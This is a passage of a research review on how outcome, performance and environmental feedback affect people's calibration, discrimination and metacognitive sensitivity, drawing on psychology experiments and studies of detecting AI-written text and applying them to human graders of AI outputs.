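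An experiment Oskamp published in 1962, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe in detail, shows that a calibration score can be misleading. Twenty-eight psychology undergraduates looked at 200 personality-test profiles and judged whether each came from a psychiatric or a medical patient. Oskamp then split them into two matched groups and gave them the same profiles again. The first group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles. For 50 of the profiles, they also found out after every ten which of their judgements were right. The second group received performance feedback after every 50 profiles, including a calibration curve and advice on how to improve it.

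Accuracy in the first group rose from 67% to 73%, while confidence stayed at 78%. In the second group, confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while accuracy stayed at 68%. Each kind of training changed only the measure it targeted. Yet the calibration score, measured here as the average gap between stated probabilities and the share correct, improved more in the first group, which had no calibration training (from 0.17 to 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.11 in the second). A manager who wanted more cautious graders and looked only at that score would therefore have chosen the wrong training.

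### Telling people how well calibrated they are

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the most intensive test of performance feedback. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, stating a probability for each one. After every session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes taking them through their calibration graph and scores. Participants improved considerably, but nearly all the improvement came with the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions gave the same result. About a third of the participants had already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

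The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An earlier study by Adams and Adams found more transfer. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that eight people in that study received calibration feedback for four days while they judged coloured dots, general statements and the weight of objects. On the fifth day they judged pairs of words, and were better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback. Varied practice may have helped, though groups of eight are too small to establish that.

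In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of their 24 trainees, three to six months after the short course or a year after the long one. They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and with eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Half were easy and half hard, depending on how far apart the two true figures were.

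To see whether people's confidence followed the difficulty of the questions, the researchers divided the change in average confidence by the change in accuracy:

$$S = \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{easy}} - \bar{p}_{\text{hard}}}{a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is average confidence and $a$ is the share correct. A person's $S$ is 1 if their confidence changes as much as their accuracy between easy and hard questions, and 0 if they are equally confident on both.

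| Group | Correct | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Answers given with 100% confidence | Share of those correct | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 22% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −2.9 | 0.006 | 10% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Researchers | 75% | −6.8 | 0.010 | 8% | 97% | 0.60 |

The trained group had the lowest calibration error and claimed certainty less than half as often as the untrained group. But their confidence tracked difficulty no better than untrained people's did, so they had apparently learned to be less confident about everything.

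This makes even the trainees' good calibration doubtful, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out. They estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. For the trained group the figure was 63%, close to the 67% they had scored both at the end of training and on this test. The trainees may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as the one they had practised on. By contrast, graders who learn caution on difficult gold items could become underconfident once a better model makes most answers easy to approve.

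The researchers did better on $S$, but they overcorrected, and all eight were underconfident overall. It isn't clear what made them more sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who were above average even in this group, wrote that they did not know how they had done it.

### A disputed gain in sorting right from wrong

Stone and Opel report that neither the 11-session study nor the later football study by Benson and Önkal found any effect of calibration feedback on discrimination. In both studies, people stated how likely their own answers were to be right, so what Stone and Opel call discrimination was metacognitive sensitivity, which did not improve even after hundreds of judgements with detailed feedback.

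One experiment appeared to show the opposite. *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments* (Sharp, Cutler and Penrod, 1988) reported that feedback improved resolution, the forecasters' word for the same index, but not calibration. If the result is right, performance feedback can teach people which of their answers to doubt. That would be the most useful outcome for a team deciding which verdicts to recheck.

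Stone and Opel think the result was probably an artefact. Participants had to produce their own answers instead of choosing between two, and they left more than a third of the questions blank. The analysis dropped these, leaving few judgements per person. Sharp and colleagues had themselves suggested that feedback might make people anxious about being evaluated and lead them to use more distinct probabilities, which inflates the index.

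The explanation is plausible, but Stone and Opel offer no direct evidence for it. Feedback may also have the reverse effect. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) found that people who received feedback on their calibration or resolution used fewer distinct probabilities afterwards. By the same logic, this would have lowered their resolution scores and could have hidden a small real gain. So the 1988 result is still an isolated finding on a weak measure, and the studies that found no gain are less conclusive than they look.

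### Four kinds of feedback on football forecasts

Benson and Önkal's study is also one of the few to compare outcome feedback directly with performance feedback. Participants forecast football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each, and received feedback before each of the last three. One group learned only the outcomes. The other groups received performance feedback on calibration, resolution, or the parts of a different breakdown of the Brier score (the covariance decomposition).

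Only calibration feedback clearly helped. People who received it became better calibrated and stopped giving probabilities that were too high. Feedback on resolution, which did not show people what to look for in a team, helped about as little as outcome feedback.

Calibration improved in a single step between the second and third sessions, so the first round of feedback did not produce the improvement. That feedback may have been too noisy. If a person spreads 55 forecasts over six probabilities, each point on the graph represents about nine games and has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants, who improved at once, saw a first graph based on 200 answers.

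Outcome feedback had very little effect on any measure. This counts against the idea that people will correct their overall overconfidence after seeing a few dozen outcomes. The participants had enough information to do so, but they would have had to tally their stated probabilities and results themselves, and perhaps few people do.

In other experiments, outcome feedback did change confidence, sometimes lowering it and sometimes raising it. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 study by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the correct answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. In a 1997 study by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident. *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence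 in Perceptual Judgments* (Petrusic and Baranski, 1997) varied difficulty within one experiment and found that feedback after every trial improved calibration when most judgements were hard and worsened it when most were easy.

Stone and Opel suggest that outcomes affect people's confidence by changing their impression of how well they are doing. An unexpectedly bad result lowers confidence, and a run of successes raises it. If so, the choice of gold items matters as much as the decision to use them. Five trick questions would make graders more cautious and a series of easy ones would make them bolder, but neither change would necessarily reflect how reliable they are on their real work.

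### Slides of paintings and sculptures

Stone and Opel tested performance feedback and environmental feedback on the same task. Their 84 participants were psychology students who knew little about art. They saw slides of artworks, mostly paintings and sculptures, from four periods between 500 BC and 1900. For each slide, the students were given two possible periods and stated the probability, in steps of ten percentage points, that the work came from the later one.

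Stone and Opel selected 100 hard slides and 100 easy ones from 360 that a separate group of 50 students had already attempted. On average, 60% of that group had placed the hard slides correctly, and 80% had placed the easy ones correctly. Stone and Opel included the easy slides to separate real gains in calibration from the hard–easy effect, because people who learn to judge their own reliability should become better calibrated on hard slides without becoming worse calibrated on easy ones.

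All the students heard a ten-minute talk on probability and calibration, then judged 50 hard and 50 easy slides. During the next 45 minutes the groups did different things:

- The performance feedback group (29 students) each received a graph of their own calibration and two to five minutes of individual advice, with emphasis on avoiding extreme probabilities. They kept the graph for the second test.
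- The environmental feedback group (30 students) heard a half-hour lecture on the features that mark each period, with slides to illustrate them. They then took a group quiz on 20 slides from the first test, and kept their notes.
- The control group (25 students) did an unrelated task.

Everyone then judged 100 new slides, again half hard and half easy. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant change within a group. The last column shows where the size of the change differed significantly between groups.

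| Measure | Performance feedback | Lecture | No feedback | Changes that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides** | | | | |
| Correct | 56.2% → 58.3% | 57.0% → 71.4%* | 58.2% → 60.4% | Lecture from both others |
| Discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092* | 0.055 → 0.056 | Lecture from both others |
| Overconfidence (points) | 18.8 → 10.6* | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 | Performance feedback from both others |
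| Calibration error | 0.095 → 0.067* | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 | None |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259* | 0.287 → 0.233* | 0.286 → 0.273 | Lecture from no feedback |
| **Easy slides** | | | | |
| Correct | 72.6% → 74.6% | 73.9% → 81.1%* | 74.8% → 79.4%* | Lecture from performance feedback |
| Discrimination | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141* | 0.112 → 0.135* | None |
| Overconfidence (points) | 4.2 → −2.2* | 4.1 → 11.2* | 4.9 → 2.3 | Lecture from both others |
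| Calibration error | 0.053 → 0.048 | 0.046 → 0.049 | 0.047 → 0.045 | None |
| Brier score | 0.187 → 0.176 | 0.177 → 0.152* | 0.175 → 0.153 | None |

On hard slides, the lecture raised accuracy by 14 points and discrimination by about 70%. Performance feedback raised neither, but it cut overconfidence by 8 points.

Adding overconfidence to the share correct gives average confidence, which shows the lecture's effect more clearly. On hard slides, average confidence rose from about 75% to 90%, almost exactly as much as accuracy, so overconfidence barely changed. On easy slides, confidence rose by about the same amount, from 78% to 92%, but accuracy rose only half as much. The handwriting labels had improved accuracy by a similar amount and left people well calibrated. The hard–easy effect should also have reduced overconfidence on the hard slides after the art lecture, but the students' increased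 confidence offset this.

Stone and Opel blame the style of teaching. The lecturer presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students could reasonably expect to get most slides right, whereas people in the handwriting experiment had to work out the rules themselves. Oskamp's first group also learned explicit rules, but they were told how their judgements had turned out as they practised, and their confidence did not rise. This suggests that instructions to graders about a model's typical mistakes should come with practice and outcome feedback, although no experiment described here varied instructions and feedback separately on the same task.

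### Are the two abilities separate?

Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training. The evidence that performance feedback doesn't teach people about the subject is fairly good. Students who received it improved their accuracy on hard slides by only 2 points, the same as the control group. Their discrimination score is weaker evidence, because they used fewer extreme probabilities after the feedback, which could have lowered the score artificially.

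The evidence that performance feedback improved calibration, and that the lecture didn't, is weaker. Changes in calibration error did not differ significantly between any of the groups, on hard slides or easy ones. The claim therefore depends on overconfidence, where the advantage of performance feedback over no feedback was barely significant on hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on easy ones (p = 0.21). Stone and Opel had reasons to prefer the overconfidence measure, and calibration error on hard slides differed in the same direction, though not significantly (p = 0.07). This experiment alone would be weak support for the claim, but Oskamp found similar effects, as did Benson and Önkal.

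It is also debatable whether the performance feedback group gained a skill. They avoided 0% and 100%, as their advisers had told them to, and gave most answers between 30% and 70%. Their average confidence fell by about 6 points on hard slides and 4 on easy ones. On the easy slides they went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident, which is a smaller error, so they did not get worse by Stone and Opel's own test.

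The measure $S$ from the earlier study, which can be calculated from the group averages, gives a stricter test. It rose from about 0.11 to 0.21 in the group given performance feedback and from 0.17 to 0.24 in the group given none, so feedback did almost nothing to help people tell hard slides from easy ones. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) similarly remarks that the few methods known to reduce overconfidence seem to work by directing people's answers, without improving their sense of how much they know.

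In the lecture, students heard which features mark each period, saw labelled slides that illustrated them, and took a quiz. Any of these could have produced the gain in discrimination, so it can't all be credited to environmental feedback. A group that saw only the labelled slides would have shown how much the explanations added. No group received outcome feedback alone, and none received both the lecture and performance feedback, although Stone and Opel recommend that training programmes include both.

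### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course with 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Such analysts routinely judge how likely claims are to be true and seldom receive timely feedback, so their work resembles expert grading more closely than classifying art slides does.

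The online course, from Hubbard Decision Research, took three to four hours. It included 200 practice questions in six tests, and after each test the analysts saw the correct answers and a summary of their calibration. The course also taught them ways to check their confidence. In one, a person who claims to be 80% sure imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if they are right and spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If they would rather spin the wheel, they should lower their confidence. In another, the analysts assumed that their answer was wrong and tried to explain why.

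Before and after the course, the analysts completed two tasks on city populations. In one they judged 20 statements true or false and gave their confidence. In the other they gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure.

The course appeared to work very well for the ranges. The analysts had been overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow, and the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy shrank by about one standard deviation (d = 1.05). On the true-or-false statements, however, they had been underconfident, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37). Their accuracy on these statements fell from 80% to 76%, a change that was not quite statistically significant. Because their underconfidence grew even though their accuracy fell, their confidence must have fallen by more than 4 points.

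Averaged over both tasks, bias fell from 21 points to 1, but it fell that far only because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on the other. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (r = −0.06 for the size of the gap). Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught analysts to be less confident but did not make them better at monitoring their own judgement. The course material warned repeatedly about overconfidence, and its scale for classifying people had two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence.

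Kelly and Mandel's study had no control group, so the changes could partly reflect practice or slight differences between the two question sets. Those explanations are less likely for the large shift on the ranges. The study also can't separate the effects of the different parts of the course, including outcome and performance feedback, which the analysts received together. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2012 study by Du and colleagues in which adding performance feedback to outcome feedback brought no further improvement. That result conflicts with Benson and Önkal's finding that outcome feedback alone did little. Kelly and Mandel also mention a training programme for geopolitical forecasters that improved calibration by reducing overconfidence.

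A course that lowers confidence could still be worth buying for an organisation whose graders are overconfident. The organisation would first need to measure their bias on the kind of verdict they give, because the same analysts were overconfident in one format and underconfident in another.

An experiment on graders would also need to test them again later. Kelly and Mandel gave their analysts the second test about two days after the course, on average, and did not follow them any further. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees still claimed certainty less often than untrained people up to a year after training, but some of them had practised on 2,200 questions.

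## Experiments on perception and self-monitoring

Measuring metacognitive sensitivity takes hundreds of judgements per person, more than most studies of probability judgement collect. Stone and Opel's students, for instance, judged only 100 slides in each test. Perception experiments can collect several hundred because each judgement takes a few seconds. The researchers also know the right answer for certain and can control each item's difficulty. They can therefore measure discrimination, response bias and metacognitive sensitivity separately in the same people.

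### Feedback on 330 judgements

Haddara and Rahnev wanted to know whether feedback strengthens correct responses automatically or only helps people change their strategy. For their first experiment, they recruited 443 people online. On each trial, a grid of 49 letters, all Xs and Os, appeared for half a second. Participants decided which letter was more common, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them, chosen at random, then saw "correct" or "wrong". After 330 trials, everyone did 150 trials of a similar task with red and blue circles, without feedback.

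An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference between the groups.

| Measure | Letters: feedback | Letters: no feedback | Colours: earlier feedback | Colours: no earlier feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (meta-$d'$) | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Spread of response bias (standard deviation of $c$) | 0.21* | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
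| Correlation between a person's $d'$ and average confidence | 0.27* | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Average time to decide (milliseconds) | 607* | 699 | 610* | 657 |

Feedback made no difference to discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity. Both groups got better at the letter task with practice, at about the same rate. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed that improvement to feedback.

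Feedback reduced response bias. Some people favoured X and others favoured O, so the average bias was close to zero in both groups. But individual biases varied less among people who received feedback. The difference appeared within the first 30 trials, which suggests a deliberate adjustment. Someone who presses X too often will see "wrong" more often after pressing X, and can then press it less.

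The evidence for this is not very strong, and the effect was small. When Haddara and Rahnev compared the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, the difference just missed significance (0.165 against 0.194, p = 0.065). With a $d'$ of 1.8 and equally common letters, a bias of 0.194 lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, and reducing the bias to 0.165 raises accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

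The effect on confidence is harder to interpret. A confidence rating of 3 out of 4 doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so the researchers could not tell whether a person was overconfident. Instead, they checked whether people with better discrimination were also more confident on average. This was true only in the group with feedback, which suggests that feedback gave people a better idea of their overall ability. The group as a whole could still have been overconfident or underconfident.

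Feedback can also change confidence for reasons unrelated to ability. In two experiments in *The effect of performance feedback on metacognitive processes*, people making perceptual decisions were more confident with accurate feedback than with none. They were also more confident after positive than after negative feedback, even when the feedback was random. This supports Stone and Opel's suggestion that outcomes affect confidence by changing people's impression of how well they are doing.

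In Haddara and Rahnev's colour task, people who had received feedback on letters were still faster than those who had not, but they were no less biased. If graders respond similarly, feedback on one kind of output may not correct their bias on another.

### How strongly the data support "no effect"

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, so Haddara and Rahnev also calculated Bayes factors, which here are how many times more probable the data are if feedback has no effect than if it has one. The Bayes factor was 8.9 for discrimination and 4.0 for metacognitive sensitivity in the letter task, and values above 3 conventionally count as substantial evidence for no effect. With about 200 people per group, the sample was also large enough to make a sizeable benefit unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of feedback runs from roughly −0.22 to 0.18 standard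 deviations for discrimination and from about −0.33 to 0.07 for metacognitive sensitivity.

The second experiment tested whether feedback needs more time to work. After exclusions, sixty people did 500 trials of the letter task on each of seven days. Both groups improved over the week, and the group with feedback ended up slightly behind on both discrimination and metacognitive sensitivity. The Bayes factors for "no effect" were only 1.9 and 1.2 respectively, which is close to no evidence either way. They rose to 5.8 and 8.6 when the researchers tested only whether feedback had helped.

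The week-long experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that feedback did not help, but it can't rule out that feedback did harm. Haddara and Rahnev call that possibility "arguably nonsensical", but under the lens model, feedback may do harm when cues are noisy.

### Kinds of feedback that may improve discrimination

Some earlier experiments did find that feedback improved discrimination. Many used the vernier task, in which people judge whether the lower of two nearly aligned lines is to the left or right of the upper one. In *The role of feedback in learning a vernier discrimination task*, Herzog and Fahle (1997) trained 49 people under five feedback conditions, with only about ten people per condition, and found that correct feedback produced more improvement than manipulated feedback. Haddara and Rahnev point out that most experiments in this field had between 6 and 36 participants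 in total, and that some researchers claimed a benefit without directly comparing the groups.

*Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* reports that participants improved consistently on a motion task with feedback and changed little without it. But the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and finding a significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differed.

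The type of feedback may also matter. Aberg and Herzog (2012), in *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently*, found that feedback after a block of vernier trials affected discrimination but not response bias, the reverse of what Haddara and Rahnev found with feedback after every trial. The result for bias makes sense, because people cannot learn from an overall score which answer they give too often. It is less clear why a score would improve discrimination, although it might encourage people to keep trying. Aberg and Herzog also found that changes in discrimination lasted overnight but changes in bias did not. Graders might therefore need feedback in every session to keep their standards steady.

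Feedback with more detail than "right" or "wrong" may teach more. In *Error-driven learning in statistical summary perception*, Fan, Turk-Browne and Taylor briefly showed people eight dots and asked them to touch the dots' average position on a screen. In the first of four experiments, 45 people made 600 attempts each. After each attempt, one group saw their touch and the true position, which gave them the distance and direction of their error. Another group received points for closeness, and a third received no feedback on individual attempts. Before and after training, everyone took a separate test in which they said which quarter of the screen contained the average position. Across the four experiments, only feedback on both distance and direction improved people's scores on this test.

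The equivalent for a grader would be a correction that marks the false sentence and gives the true figure, instead of only marking the verdict wrong. But the comparison is loose, because even the detailed feedback worked only when people reached towards the dots. The benefit may depend on how the brain learns from movement errors, which would not help someone reading an answer.

False feedback can affect judgements of items other than those that receive it. Liu, Dosher and Lu (2015), in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting accounts for accuracy and induced bias in perceptual learning*, modelled several vernier experiments in which feedback wrongly labelled one very small leftward offset as rightward. Feedback on the clearer offsets was accurate, yet people became more likely to answer "right" to those as well. They quickly shifted back when the false feedback stopped. *Dissecting the Roles of Supervised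 and Unsupervised Learning in Perceptual Discrimination Judgments* similarly reports that manipulated feedback on impossible trials shifted people's criterion on possible ones.

In the category-learning experiment by Ashby and Vucovich, exceptions near the boundary harmed learning less than exceptions scattered at random. The vernier results suggest that errors on borderline items can still do harm if they are all in the same direction. If whoever labels the gold items always marks doubtful answers as correct, graders may become too lenient on clearer mistakes as well.

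### Accuracy and confidence can rise without better self-monitoring

People can become more accurate and more confident without getting better at telling which of their judgements are wrong. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016) had 30 people judge which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. Only some of the dots moved together. After each judgement, participants bet 1 or 10 virtual points that they were right, then saw their updated score.

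Over 660 trials in one day, the share of dots that had to move together for people to get 62.5% of their answers right fell from about 22% to 15%. Confidence improved by a similar amount. But the area under the type 2 ROC curve, which measures how well the bets separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.78, 0.79 and 0.81 in the three sessions, a change that was not significant. Even the slight rise could have come from better discrimination, which tends to increase this measure. (The researchers also applied weak electrical stimulation to participants' heads, with no detectable effect.)

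Everyone received feedback, so the study cannot isolate its effect. With 30 people, it could also have missed a small gain. Still, after seeing several hundred outcomes, people were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers to doubt.

### When the thing to detect is rare

As AI models improve, graders will often be looking for a few bad outputs among many good ones. Experiments on rare targets suggest that feedback has a large effect on response bias in such searches.

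In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Each person did 600 trials with feedback and 600 without. In each set, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but only 10% of the remaining 400 did. Nobody told participants about the change. The analysis included 51 people.

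When blue dots became rare, the same people called fewer ambiguous dots blue with feedback and more of them blue without it. Their ability to tell blue dots from other dots stayed about the same in both conditions. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same result for people with feedback. Without feedback, people widened their definition of the target unless they had just completed the feedback condition, in which case they kept the stricter standard they had learned there.

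Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep something constant as targets become rarer. Without feedback, they can track only their own answers. If they notice they rarely say "blue", they may start calling more doubtful cases "blue". With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "blue" less. The experiments changed only the feedback, not what people paid attention to, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

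Feedback can therefore lead a grader to make fewer mistakes overall but pass more bad outputs. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and separates good from bad with a $d'$ of 2. The table compares the threshold that minimizes mistakes on an even mix of good and bad outputs with the one that minimizes them on this batch.

| Threshold | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly rejected | Total mistakes |
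|---|---|---|---|
| Best for an even mix | 84 of 100 | 143 of 900 | 159 |
| Best when one output in ten is bad | 46 of 100 | 16 of 900 | 70 |

A grader who moves from the first threshold to the second makes fewer than half as many mistakes but misses more than half of the bad outputs. The change makes sense if missing a bad output and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, but the first threshold is better if missing a bad output is nine times as harmful. If feedback is only "correct" or "wrong", it treats the two mistakes as equal and may push graders towards the second threshold.

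The people who set up the grading could counter this by giving more weight to missed bad outputs in the feedback, or by making bad outputs more common among the gold items than in the real work. Either change would probably make graders reject more good outputs. The same problem arises in medical labelling when disease is rare.

If a new model makes fewer serious mistakes, graders who receive no feedback may start to reject answers for flaws they used to overlook, and the model will seem to have improved less than it has. Graders who receive feedback may instead let more mistakes through, and the improvement will look too large. A team could check for either shift by asking graders to judge a fixed set of old outputs again.

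Lyu and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Levari and others that also found standards widening when people without feedback looked for threatening faces and for unethical proposals for scientific experiments. Judging a research proposal is much closer to what graders do than judging colours or shapes.

### Training people to know their own ability

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve self-knowledge directly. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) studied when people use reminders instead of relying on memory. Participants had to remember where to drag certain numbered circles on a screen. They could earn 10 points per circle from memory, or fewer with a reminder. To choose well, they had to know how good their memory was, much as a grader needs to know when to ask for a second opinion.

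The training took only five practice trials. Before each one, people predicted what percentage of the circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their prediction, their actual score, and a message stating whether they had underestimated or overestimated themselves. A control group practised without predictions or feedback.

In the first experiment, with 164 people, the average gap between predicted and actual performance on the main task was 16 percentage points after training, against 26 in the control group. When everyone gave a second estimate at the end of the task, the gap had fallen to 11 points in the trained group and 16 in the control group. Both groups used reminders more than they should have, but the trained group overused them less.

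The second experiment, with 416 people, separated the parts of the training. The gap was 25 points with practice alone, 28 when people also made predictions, 18 when they also saw their scores, and 19 when a message also told them whether they were over- or underconfident. Making predictions without seeing scores therefore did not narrow the gap, and adding the message to the scores did not narrow it further.

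This training tended to raise confidence in underconfident people and lower it in overconfident ones, whereas the intelligence analysts' course seems to have made everyone more cautious. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ngai and Gilbert had planned to use bias, including its direction, as the main measure, and the second experiment found no significant effect on it. The results above ignore direction, and the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance.

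If the effect is real, 25 remembered or forgotten circles per person were enough to produce it. Benson and Önkal told some football forecasters only the outcomes, and these forecasters barely improved despite seeing far more than 25, perhaps because they had to do their own tallying. A grading platform could easily do the tallying for graders by asking them to predict their score on the next ten gold items and then showing them the predicted and actual scores.

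Better self-knowledge may not change behaviour unless people have a reason to use it. Ngai and Gilbert report that nine training trials in an earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert improved people's estimates of their memory, but not their use of reminders. That study did not pay people for choosing well. The newer experiments gave a bonus to the top half of scorers, but they also differed from the earlier study in other ways.

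These estimates concern performance on a whole task and do not show whether people knew which circles they would forget, so they are evidence about calibration, not metacognitive sensitivity. Ngai and Gilbert also describe a 2019 experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gave people feedback on their confidence ratings instead of their perceptual decisions. People's metacognitive accuracy improved, even on a memory task they had not trained on, but other researchers have criticised the findings.

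In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with a language model available to help. Some also received "metacognitive feedback" after each problem. This feedback described how they had used the model and what that meant for their practice, but never indicated whether their answers were right.

People who received this feedback asked the assistant for complete answers less often, and scored about 5 percentage points higher on a later test without it. But their confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average area under the curve was between 0.70 and 0.76 in all five groups, with no significant difference between them.

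This is weak evidence that metacognitive sensitivity stayed the same, because the test had only six questions and the researchers had to exclude 303 people who got all of them right or all of them wrong. The study also doesn't test the effect of outcome feedback, since everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. It does show that people can use AI more carefully and learn more without getting measurably better at knowing when they are wrong.

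### From letters and dots to written answers

Haddara and Rahnev warn that their results may not hold for more complex tasks, especially outside perception. In the letter task, everyone knew what to look for, and performance depended on how much they could take in within half a second. They could not learn anything new about Xs and Os from being told they were wrong. A grader who learns that they wrongly accepted an answer can reread it, find the mistake and watch for similar ones. The lack of an effect on discrimination is therefore weak evidence about graders who still have warning signs to learn, though it may be stronger evidence about those who already know the signs but overlook them when reading quickly.

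The null result for metacognitive sensitivity has a similar limitation. The letter grids were much alike, so people could not learn that they judged some kinds better than others. Written answers differ in subject, length and type of mistake, so feedback could teach graders which kinds they judge less reliably, if they see enough of each.

The findings on response bias are more likely to apply to graders, because people can count their own answers and errors whatever they are judging. But it is less clear what counts as correct for a long answer than for a grid of letters. An answer may contain nine true sentences and a false one, and experts may disagree about whether to accept it. A grader who learns only that their verdict was wrong may not know which sentence mattered.

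Repeating these experiments with long answers would also take a lot of time. At five minutes per answer, 330 judgements would take each grader about 27 hours, and the 3,500 in the week-long experiment would take about 290.

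## Experiments on learning to recognise AI-made text and images

Judging whether a person or a machine made something is more like grading than counting letters is, because people have to read a paragraph or inspect a picture and can learn new warning signs as they go. Researchers still know the right answer for certain, since they know where each item came from.

### Short trainings on early text generators

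In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to read five short passages and say whether a person or a language model had written each one. The passages were stories, news articles and recipes. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and far weaker than today's models, yet people without training were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

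The researchers then gave 1,170 other people one of three short trainings before the same task.

- Instructions (52% correct): people read that repetition and factual mistakes could help them, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- Labelled examples (55%): people guessed who or what had written each of three practice passages. After each guess they saw the right answer and a short explanation of what gave it away.
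- Paired comparisons (53%): people saw the same three passages, each next to one from the other source, and guessed which was the machine's. They then saw the answer and the same explanation.

Only training with labelled examples did significantly better than no training, and the gain was not significant for any single kind of text. Because people guessed before they saw each answer, this training also gave them outcome feedback, and the explanations added environmental feedback. The training also changed what people looked at. In a sample of their comments, the share about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

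The training raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. They could call a passage "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine-written, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from about 50% to 65%. Since only 55% of all answers were right, at least one in seven of the "definitely" answers were wrong, and probably many more.

Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested similar training with GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. All 252 participants judged three practice replies to health questions. Half then learned whether they had been right and saw notes pointing out repetition and redundant wording in the replies. The other half saw neither, so the study compares labelled examples with unlabelled ones. The labels and notes made no detectable difference. But each person judged only three replies in the test, so the difference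 between the groups had a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. The study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Clark and colleagues found.

### Feedback on 17 pairs of texts

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, gave people feedback throughout the task but no explanations. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, continue hundreds of Czech texts, including fiction, blogs and speech, from the first 500 words of each. They then put about 100 words of the model's continuation next to about 100 words of the real one.

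The participants were 254 native Czech speakers, mostly in their twenties. For each of 17 pairs of texts, they said which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Three further pairs served only as attention checks. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw which text was which and their success rate after every pair. The others saw their results only at the end.

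People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and people without it 55.4%. Accuracy rose over the session only in the group with feedback. The fitted trend implies a rise of roughly 20 percentage points from the first pair to the last, although the raw figures vary a lot. Because people chose between two texts, the gain came from telling them apart better, not from a change in response bias.

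In Haddara and Rahnev's letter task, 330 rounds of feedback had produced no such gain. The Czech readers had more to learn because many of them started with a false belief. They tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, but they found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs. Someone who always followed this rule would get about five of the 17 pairs right, compared with eight or nine by guessing. People need far fewer outcomes to notice that a rule they rely on keeps failing than to discover a weak new cue.

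Feedback weakened people's belief that human text is more readable than AI text, but did not remove it. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were about eight times as high when people found the human text more readable as when they found the AI text more readable. With feedback, they were about three times as high. People without feedback also seemed to expect AI text to be formal and static, and they did better when it was. Those differences in style had little effect on people with feedback. Several people without feedback were wrong on most pairs, which suggests that they could see a difference between the texts but mistook which kind was AI-made. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong on most pairs.

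### Did feedback improve calibration?

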